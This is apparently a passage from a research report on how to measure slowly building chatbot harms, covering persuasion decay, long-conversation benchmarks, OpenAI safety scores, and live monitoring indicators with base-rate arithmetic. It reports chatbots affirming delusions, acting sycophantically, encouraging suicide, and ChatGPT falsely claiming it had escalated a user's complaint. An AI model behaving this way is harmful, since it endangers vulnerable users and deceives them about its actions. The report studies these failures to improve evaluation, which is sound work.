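Persuasive effects fade, though not completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study also led by Hackenburg, found that conversations with GPT-4o averaging nine minutes kept 36–42% of their effect after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their newer experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the effect of human persuaders nor any effect on donations was still detectable.

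An effect that fades can still build up if new conversations renew it faster than it disappears. Let s be the shift from one conversation and r the share of the accumulated shift that survives until the next. If every conversation pushes in the same direction by the same amount, then:

shift after n conversations = s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose that each of the office worker's evening conversations makes her 0.3 points more suspicious on a scale of 100. If 40% of an effect survives for 30 days, r is 0.4^(1/30), or about 0.97. After 60 evenings, the result depends heavily on what one assumes:

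| Assumption | Total shift after 60 evenings |
|---|---|
| Every conversation adds 0.3 points and nothing fades | 18 points |
| Every conversation adds 0.3 points and 60% fades each month | 8.4 points |
| Later conversations only renew the effect of the first | 0.3 points |

The middle figure is about the size of the shift an elite debater produced. But the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could not have detected the individual steps, because their estimates had margins of error of roughly 1.5 points. A single-session test could therefore find no effect from a chatbot that considerably shifted its regular users' opinions. The effect probably fades less regularly than the formula assumes. If 60% disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but the follow-up found 14% of the original effect. Part of a change of opinion may last much longer than the rest.

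The third assumption could also be right. People may react mainly to arguments they have not heard before, and the office worker's chatbot would have little new to argue after a few evenings. Friends and colleagues can also counter its influence between conversations.

In most groups of conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for reality distortion, the distortion became more serious as the conversation went on, with users seeking validation, receiving it and building on it. Conversations flagged for deference about values or actions were more often stable. The analysis covered only flagged conversations, so it does not show how often doubtful beliefs grow or fade in ordinary use. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracked beliefs more directly, by asking people for their views before, during and after four-turn conversations with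 GPT-5. Different people's beliefs took different paths, which a single measurement at the end would have missed.

There is much less evidence on effects across sessions. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no growth in certainty, but participants chose a topic for each session and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the trial did not test whether a chatbot can strengthen one belief by returning to it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. In that study, 770 Italian adults discussed the same subject with the same model once a week for four weeks and reported after each session how much their opinion had changed. The data could show whether reported change grows from week to week, but there was no control group because every participant talked to a model. The researchers also asked the models to point out fallacies and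 encouraged participants to argue back, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy.

The idea that chatbots persuade people gradually is still mostly an extrapolation from single conversations. Single conversations clearly change opinions, and part of the change can last for months, but none of these experiments shows that ten conversations move a belief further than one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The evidence for deference is somewhat stronger, because a randomised trial found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more inclined to bring it their personal problems. But the change appeared early and then persisted, so the trial does not show that deference grows with each week of use.

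## Testing long conversations before release

A trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues takes a month, which may be longer than a provider wants to wait before releasing a model. The provider can get results faster by testing the chatbot's responses in long conversations with a simulated user. Such a test can show whether the chatbot affirms a delusion in its fortieth response, but not how that response affects a real person.

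### Where the user's messages come from

The user's side of a test conversation can come from a script, a second model or an old transcript. The choice determines which parts of the conversation stay fixed when testers swap one chatbot for another.

| Design | Who writes the user's messages | Who writes the chatbot's earlier responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue | the testers, in advance | the tested model, or the testers |
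| Simulated user | a second model, as the conversation proceeds | the tested model |
| Replayed transcript | a real user, in the past | the chatbot that user was talking to |

A script gives every chatbot the same messages, which makes the results easy to compare. But a script for the office worker would have her accuse her department of a campaign in message 40 even if the chatbot had talked her out of the idea in message 10. A simulated user, played by a model, can react to what the chatbot says, so a good early response can improve the rest of the conversation. But each chatbot then has a different conversation, which makes the results harder to compare, and the user is only as realistic as the model that plays her. A replayed transcript uses messages from a real person, but that person wrote them in reply to a different chatbot.

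### A script of 116 turns

IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes a scripted test that Luke Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London published in April 2026. They created a persona called Lee, whose casual interest in the idea that reality is a simulation becomes a delusion over 116 turns.

Of the five models they tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant came out as low-risk. Grok 4.1 Fast praised Lee's readiness for suicide, and GPT-4o suggested that he contact a paranormal investigator. When Lee wanted a letter explaining his theories to his family, Gemini 3 Pro warned that they would see the theories only as signs of a mental breakdown. GPT-5.2 declined to write the letter and offered a different one, in which Lee would admit that his thoughts had become overwhelming. GPT-5.2 stayed safer than GPT-4o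 even as the conversation grew longer.

The test is unusually long, but it covers only one invented man with one delusion. The ranking might differ for someone seeking career advice.

### Simulated users

Researchers usually reach a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, while most people use a website or an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. Kimi K2, an openly available model, played the user in conversations that each began with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the website conversations.

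Two assistants graded each response for four desirable behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help, and four undesirable ones, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much undesirable behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, and referred users to outside help about a fortieth as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website than through the API.

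A tester therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount. OpenAI's documentation recommends these API versions for evaluating how ChatGPT behaves on its website, but the website can add its own instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API version two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed completely.

Averaging over a single conversation also loses the order of events, as averaging over all traffic does. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often but at different points, with GPT-4o's referrals peaking at the fourth turn. A referral that early may come before the user has mentioned anything alarming, and she may need it more at the eighteenth turn.

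The two human graders' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the desirable and undesirable totals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5, which also graded the responses, than with the other human. The main results held whichever grader the researchers used, but 14 conversations per version are too few to establish small differences.

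A chatbot might also fail a deluded user simply because it handles distress badly. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from mishandling the delusion itself by giving every delusional conversation a matched control. Its 30 invented users are based on 40 real case reports, and each user has two versions. Both versions open with the same messages and become distressed on the same schedule, ending with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others, but only one is deluded. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played the users in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each.

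With a minimal prompt, fewer than 5% of responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open-weight models. All six models stayed below 6% in the control conversations, as expected, since those users had no delusion to confirm.

A more informative measure is how often the chatbot directed the user to professional or social support. Delusional framing made this up to 4.5 times less frequent, although the models recognised distress about equally often with and without it, so noticing distress was evidently not the main difficulty. When the user was deluded, having a model assess the user's distress before it replied did not help. Results improved when the model assessed the delusion and then wrote itself a recommendation for how to respond, but some of the difference remained.

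The grading model agreed well with human annotators on the three safety measures, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.82. Agreement on empathy was much weaker, at 0.31 to 0.55, so the study is better evidence about whether a chatbot intervened than about its tone.

The simulated user deteriorates on a fixed schedule, whatever the chatbot writes. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means Aquilina and colleagues can measure only how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, not whether the chatbot made her worse.

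Some testers examine how the whole conversation develops. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes 810 simulated conversations with nine models. The researchers sorted the conversations into low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery. Concerning behaviour often built up over the conversation instead of coming from a single response. When a chatbot intervened early, its behaviour was also better for the next five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest.

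Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran a much larger test. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Digital Trends reports that Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

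Most of the models in Transluce's test were still too willing to help with a task, such as writing a farewell note, when the user's distress should have been apparent. The office worker also asked for help with a task, a timeline of missed meetings, and her conversation contained far fewer warning signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models tested by the company Mpathic, which handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs of an eating disorder. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of Mpathic, added that chatbots' advice tends to get worse in long conversations.

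### Replaying real transcripts

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on real conversations instead of invented users. It takes 589 excerpts, involving 18 people, from the logs of delusional spirals described earlier and has the models answer in place of the original chatbot.

Each excerpt has up to 20 messages. The tested model first answers the user's opening message. The researchers score this answer and discard it, then show the model the opening message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and ask for another answer. They continue to the end of the excerpt, so the model always responds to the real conversation rather than to its own earlier answers. GPT-5.1 grades the answers for 16 behaviours in five categories. The table gives the share of answers that showed the behaviours in four of those categories.

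| Category | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic interest | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Every tested model did better than the original chatbot in these four categories, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original responses. Much of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They looked for passages where the chatbot had shown the behaviour, so a second attempt will show it less often, just as rerolling only the dice that landed on six will produce fewer sixes. The original conversations may also have included system instructions or saved memories that the test left out. It is fairer to compare the two replayed models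 with each other, and the delusional share still fell by more than two thirds between them.

This progress has not been steady. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3% in the delusional category. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviours in 27.0% of responses, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% in the delusional category and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. The fifth category, discouraging harm, is desirable behaviour. GPT-5.4 did this in 63.2% of responses, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbot and 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. A model can therefore score low on harmful behaviour while doing little to help.

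When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before each excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of this kind of increase could come from the chatbot's bad behaviour in the added messages, since models tend to repeat their earlier behaviour. After accounting for that, Moore and colleagues still found that each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relational behaviour by about six. The main test cannot show this effect because they limited its excerpts to 20 messages, partly so that people could check every excerpt for identifying details.

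Because the original chatbot wrote the earlier responses, a replay mainly tests recovery, or whether a new model will stop supporting a theory that another chatbot has endorsed for several turns. Mehta and colleagues recommended testing this ability. A replay cannot show whether the new model would have endorsed the theory in the first place, and a model that reliably changed the subject early might never face these conversations in real use.

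The grader matched human judgements 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566 (a measure of agreement similar to alpha). The sample is also narrow. One participant supplied three of the excerpts and another supplied 99, although leaving out any one person did not reverse the highlighted comparisons between models. The made-up names that replaced real ones sometimes came with professional titles, which might have alerted a model that it was being tested.

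### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update. By October it had new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, and that month's model scored much higher on them than its predecessor. The Decoder reports that the share of responses following OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm rose less, from 77% to 91%. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

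OpenAI runs tests with a simulated user, which it calls dynamic benchmarks, and scores them by the share of responses that do not violate policy. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions added to ChatGPT in August. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different documents.

| Model | Document | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
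|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | July | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | July | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | July | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

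Newer models did not always do better on these deliberately hard cases. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in all three categories, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the loss in mental health but not in self-harm.

In August, the new version scored 90.1% on self-harm, significantly lower than the 96.7% of the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to investigate why the two results differed. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, in which case the drop matters less than it appears to. Or the live experiments may have been too small to detect a change in something so rare. The wide error bars for GPT-5.1 suggest this can happen. The August card gives no sample sizes for the live experiments, so readers can't tell which explanation is more likely.

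Digital Trends does not name the models behind the 99% and 86% scores that OpenAI reported for long conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score of 85.6% rounds to 86%, but this may be a coincidence.

All these scores are shares of responses. Because the grader has read every response in each conversation, OpenAI could use the same data to report how many conversations contained a violation, when the first one came and whether the model recovered. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, the July card already gives a worst-case success rate across attack scenarios. For mental health it gives an average, and OpenAI still reported an average for GPT-6 Astra. The independent tests have a similar limitation, since the DelusionEval scores are shares of responses and the main scores of Kirgis and colleagues are averages per turn.

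### Simulating a release

OpenAI also forecasts how a new model will behave in everyday traffic, using a method it now calls deployment simulation. It used the same method for its harassment estimate for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and replaced the last response in each with one from the new model.

OpenAI's method replays conversations as DelusionEval does, but uses ordinary conversations instead of harmful ones. Since the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI has improved the method by also simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the simulated violation rates with the actual ones. The two typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare violations. To cancel out some of this error, OpenAI compares the new model's simulation with the old model's simulation instead of with live traffic.

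OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the content rules about as often overall as GPT-5.5. Disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of conversation turns, while disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many categories at once, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

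The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, compared with the 56 it had earlier estimated for GPT-5.5. But it found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models in the same way, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes to the simulation.

The simulation still cannot detect harms that build up slowly. If GPT-5.6 Sol agreed slightly more readily than GPT-5.5 and gradually made users more suspicious, no such users would appear in the simulated conversations, because GPT-5.5 wrote every response before the last one. Long sessions also carry little weight, because each conversation contributes only one response.

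### How far the tests agree

The other large developers have run comparable tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes an August 2025 exercise in which the two companies tested their public models in simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious than several of OpenAI's about helping with misuse, but were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. Both companies stressed that the scenarios were artificial. They also tested through API access with relaxed safety filters, which ordinary users do not have.

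The independent tests gave fairly consistent broad rankings. Recent GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o whether the test used a script, simulated users or replayed transcripts. Grok did badly in all three designs, though the versions tested differed. Because the designs have different weaknesses, this agreement is good evidence that the tests detect something real about the models.

The percentages are much less consistent. GPT-5.5 failed in 18% of its responses in OpenAI's dynamic mental health benchmark, but confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of responses in the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues. The two tests used different policies, graders and simulated users. A provider can use such scores to compare two versions on the same test, but not to predict how many people a version will harm.

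### Real users, memory and time

A prediction of that kind would have to account for how people react. The office worker might close the app after an unhelpful answer, or mention the chatbot's theory to a colleague who laughs at it. Kimi K2 was instructed to play a "seeker" personality and talked only with the chatbot. OpenAI's live experiments involve real users, but the results it reports from them cover the chatbot's responses, not what happened to the people who received them.

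The tests also leave out saved memory. On the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next. This was sensible for their comparison, but it removed the feature that could carry the office worker's suspicions from one evening to the next. Moore and colleagues also left out memory systems, and they warn that their results may understate how often some deployed chatbots behave this way.

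Time is the hardest part of long use to reproduce. Twenty turns might take up a single evening, but the office worker's case developed over two months. A provider could link sixty simulated sessions, carry the saved memories from each to the next, and use a second model to generate her messages. This would help test whether the chatbot's responses get worse as it saves more of her account of her colleagues.

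To find out whether she gets worse, the provider would have to specify how she changes between sessions, including whether she phones her sister and how much last night's conversation still affects her. No trial has measured these things over two months. A simulation would depend on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of how far her opinion shifted, and its result would vary just as widely.

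## Measuring sessions and users in a live service

After release, a provider can study conversations with real users instead of simulated ones. It can link conversations from the same account and track how a person's use changes from week to week.

Routine monitoring makes little use of these links. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, responses and uploaded files for content that may be harmful or break OpenAI's policies. When the tools flag something, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response. Each check covers a single item, so the provider has to group the flags by session or person to measure a harm that builds up slowly.

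### Indicators for a session

Each indicator below describes how a session develops. The cut-offs, such as ten responses or five, are only illustrations.

| Indicator | Numerator and denominator | Harm it tracks | How soon it moves | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Flagged share of a session's last ten responses minus the share of its first ten, averaged over sessions with at least 20 | Delusional spirals, growing agreement | Days after a release | Sessions that are bad from the start, and harm spread over many short sessions |
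| Recovery | Flagged responses followed by five unflagged ones / flagged responses with at least five more after them | Delusional spirals | Days after a release | Users who leave soon after a flagged response |
| Time to first flag | Sessions with their first flag at a given turn / sessions that reached that turn without one | Early validation of a delusion | Days after a release | Everything after the first flag |

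The slope distinguishes sessions that have the same error rate. Suppose two sessions each have 50 responses, five of them flagged. If the flagged responses are all in the first ten in one session and all in the last ten in the other, the slopes are −50 and +50 percentage points. Early and late responses have to be compared within the same session, because people who reach a fiftieth response differ from people who stop after three.

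A grader can also score severity instead of marking pass or fail. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes Psychosis-bench, a benchmark in which a judging model rates every response in a 12-turn scenario. The judge scores how far each response confirms a delusion, from 0 (grounding the user) to 2 (amplifying the belief). It also scores assistance with harmful plans on a similar scale and counts offers of help. A provider could apply the same scales to live sessions and would then notice a rise from 0 to 1 before any response reached 2.

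Recovery matters because a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier messages. A chatbot that starts failing once in 10,000 responses and takes ten responses to recover has about the same per-response error rate, 0.1%, as one that fails once in 1,000 and recovers immediately. The first is more dangerous to a user who is forming a delusion. Recovery time is easy to misread because the chatbot may seem to have recovered when the user has only changed the subject, and the calculation leaves out users who are alarmed by a bad response and close the app.

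### Indicators for a person

The office worker's sessions were short and mostly unremarkable, so a provider would have to look at her account as a whole.

| Indicator | Numerator and denominator | Harm it tracks | How soon it moves | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly prevalence | Users who show a sign this week / users active this week | Delusion, dependence | Slowly, because it includes old cases | Whether cases are new, and people who have left |
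| Incidence | Users who show a sign after eight weeks without one / active users with eight clear weeks | Delusion, dependence | As soon as new cases develop | New users with no history |
| Persistence | Users flagged in each of the last three weeks / users active in all three | Lasting delusion or dependence | Three weeks at the earliest | Shorter episodes |
| Growth in hours or night-time use | Users whose weekly hours, or hours after midnight, doubled within four weeks / users active throughout | Dependence, mania, lost sleep | One to four weeks | Deadlines, night shifts and new babies |
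| Statements of exclusivity | Users who say they have or want nobody else to talk to / active users | Dependence that displaces people | Unknown, possibly months | Users who withdraw without mentioning it |

When the number of cases is steady, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by how long a case lasts. OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania came to about 490,000 users a week. If a case lasts three weeks, about 163,000 people develop signs every week, but if it lasts 20 weeks, about 24,500 do.

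Incidence also responds faster than prevalence to a change in the model. Suppose cases last ten weeks on average and a new model version doubles the number of new cases each week. Prevalence rises by only a tenth in the first week and takes seven weeks to rise by half.

Statements of exclusivity are the closest a transcript comes to recording displacement. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. In March 2025, he told ChatGPT it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. According to court records, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Raine that he let his brother see, but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. Raine died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility.

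The statement came about six months after he started regular use, so this indicator can appear late. Such statements were also very rare in the histories Nguyen and colleagues studied. A provider should also count the chatbot's replies to such statements, because a reply in which the chatbot competes with a user's brother is a fault in the model, whatever state the user is in.

None of these indicators measures gradual persuasion well. A provider could count users who ask the chatbot for moral verdicts week after week, but that would measure deference rather than persuasion. To find out whether a user's opinion has changed, the provider would usually have to ask them.

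### The Brooks transcript

The case of Allan Brooks, the man who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, is a useful test of these indicators because his whole transcript survives. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He and ChatGPT exchanged over a million words in 300 hours, and for around three weeks he was paranoid and believed that the fate of the world depended on him.

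Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission and analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had built for its research with MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT and had released publicly. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, gives the results:

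| Classifier | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Unwavering agreement with the user | more than 85% |
| Affirming that the user is unique | more than 90% |

These classifiers score one message at a time, so a provider would notice the pattern only if it added up the flags for each user. A provider tracking the slope might have missed him, because the slope is zero when 85% of messages are flagged throughout a conversation.

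However, a provider can't tell whether 85% is exceptional without running the same classifiers on ordinary accounts. Chatbots often agree with people, and neither percentage shows how often the classifiers would flag messages in a contented user's conversation about, say, a kitchen renovation. Adler also chose the transcript because the conversation had gone badly.

Hours of use require less interpretation. Three hundred hours over three weeks to a month is 10 to 14 hours a day, which a provider could have noticed without reading the conversations.

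Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore writes that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

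### Rare signs and false alarms

Brooks would have been easy to pick out. Most cases are less extreme, and any method sensitive enough to find them will also flag people who are well.

Two numbers describe such a method. Sensitivity, which is the same as recall, is the share of true cases it flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and that 0.07% of users are true cases. Among a million users:

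true cases flagged = 700 × 0.80 = 560

others flagged = 999,300 × 0.01 ≈ 9,993

share of flagged users who are true cases = 560 / 10,553 ≈ 5.3%

The classifier would be wrong about roughly 19 in every 20 users it flagged. Across 700 million users, it would wrongly flag seven million people a week.

The provider can demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone, but it then misses more true cases. OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision and recall, and says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. With invented figures for three settings of the same classifier, the trade-off looks like this for a million users:

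| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 99% | 560 | 9,993 | 5% |
| Medium | 65% | 99.9% | 455 | 999 | 31% |
| Strict | 40% | 99.99% | 280 | 100 | 74% |

Even the loose setting may be optimistic. Mehta and colleagues used a model to label delusional messages. It found 80% of those that users wrote, with a precision of 67%. If those rates held throughout their logs, its specificity was only about 94%. Ordinary users' messages should be easier to label than those of people who have been deluded for weeks, but each user sends many messages. If one flagged message is enough to flag a person, and the average person sends 26 a week, then 99% specificity for people over a week requires about 99.96% for messages.

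Requiring flags in several consecutive weeks helps a great deal if false alarms are independent from week to week. A true case that lasts three weeks has a 0.8³ chance of being flagged in all three, which leaves 358 of the 700. Anyone else has a 0.01³ chance, or about one in a million. But some false alarms will recur every week for the same reason. If a tenth of them come from people such as novelists, whose ordinary use resembles a delusion, about 1,000 will remain after three weeks and precision will be 26%. Waiting also delays detection. Brooks's paranoia lasted around three weeks, so this indicator would have flagged him at about the time the paranoia was ending.

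A test of parental alerts gives a rough idea of how a deployed system performs. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a US watchdog, set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. Its testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and none of those accounts produced a parental alert. Broader testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories.

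OpenAI told Common Sense that alerts begin only after the accounts have been linked for three hours. Common Sense replied that some, but not all, of its accounts were within that window. An alert with 80% sensitivity would miss three independent cases in a row less than 1% of the time, so missed alerts on even a few accounts outside the window would suggest that sensitivity for new accounts was below 80%. But OpenAI also objects that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). If that is right, the test provides little evidence about sensitivity.

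### Correcting the total

A provider that wants to know how many users are affected, and not which ones, can work with a poor classifier as long as it knows how poor. The share of users flagged is:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

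In the example, the classifier flags 1.0553% of users, so the estimate is 0.000553 / 0.79, or 0.07%. This is correct even though 95% of the flags are wrong.

This works only while the error rates stay the same, and a new model version can change them. If the new version writes more warmly, a grader that reads both sides of the conversation may mistake more ordinary chats for attachment. Users may also pick up some of the chatbot's vocabulary. The table shows what happens if the provider keeps using the old error rates.

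| What changes with the new version | Actual prevalence | Flagged share | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07% | 1.055% | 0.07% |
| True cases double | 0.14% | 1.111% | 0.14% |
| Specificity falls from 99% to 98.9% | 0.07% | 1.155% | 0.20% |
| Specificity rises from 99% to 99.1% | 0.07% | 0.955% | −0.06% |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% | 0.07% | 1.041% | 0.05% |

A fall of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity makes cases appear to nearly triple, and an equal rise produces an impossible negative estimate. OpenAI likewise warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its own estimates for such rare events, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

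The provider can avoid specificity altogether if clinicians review a random sample of the flagged users from each version and establish the precision directly:

prevalence = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

It still needs the sensitivity, which is harder to measure because the missed cases are hidden among the unflagged users. In the example, they are 140 people among about 989,000, or about one in 7,000.

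The clinicians make mistakes too. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If every response has a right answer, and two clinicians err independently and equally often, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is the probability that a given clinician is right. Agreement of 71–77% then implies that each is right about 82–87% of the time.

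Suppose a clinician reviews the flagged users, of whom 5.3% are true cases, and is right 85% of the time for true and false cases alike. She will confirm most of the true cases, but also 15% of the false alarms. She will therefore call about 19% of the flagged users true cases, and the provider's estimate will be 0.25% instead of 0.07%. A majority vote of three such clinicians still gives about twice the true figure.

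Real reviews may go better than this. OpenAI's clinicians judged the quality of responses in serious situations, where there is more room for reasonable disagreement than there is over whether a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. But delusion is not always obvious either. The human raters in the study by Mehta and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages. A provider should therefore correct for the errors of its reviewers as well as those of its classifier, and recheck both with each version.

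### What a transcript leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on how to read the text, the user's state of mind would still be uncertain. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, argues this from clinical experience. Two people can write similar things while one is agitated and fixed in a belief and the other is calm and open to argument. Disturbed thinking also predicts real-world harm poorly. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others who are hard to follow and seem detached from reality pose no risk to anyone.

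The article therefore proposes measuring the user as well as the conversation. After a short exchange, researchers would ask how certain the user feels, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. The researchers would then track the user's sleep that night and their later behaviour. Asking the office worker how certain she felt might have revealed the change that was ambiguous in sixty transcripts.

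Three kinds of information from outside the conversation could supplement the transcripts:

| Indicator | Numerator and denominator | Harm it tracks | How soon it moves | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wellbeing surveys | Total change in score / people who answered both surveys | Dependence, isolation, changed opinions | About a week for attachment, longer for isolation | People who stop answering, or whose delusion makes them feel well |
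| Complaints | Users who report psychological harm / active users | Mostly delusion that has ended | After the episode | Users who think nothing is wrong |
| Clinical reports | Suspected chatbot-related episodes / chatbot users in the same population | Severe delusion, suicidal crisis | Probably months | People who never see a clinician |

Brooks's case shows how a complaint can fail to reach the company even when a user makes one. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation and later said that it was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot had no such ability. A user who believed ChatGPT would have had no reason to contact the company, so the complaint would not have been counted.

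Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team and described a severe psychological impact. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. The next gave general advice about hallucinations and suggested giving bad responses a thumbs-down. Ratings are a weak substitute for complaints, because Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favorably.

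The JMIR article proposes a surveillance system run by clinicians, who would file a brief report whenever they suspected that a chatbot had played a part in an episode and invite the patient to donate transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to later events in the patient's health records, including hospital admissions, use of mental health legislation, medication changes and self-harm. Participants could also join low-risk supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy.

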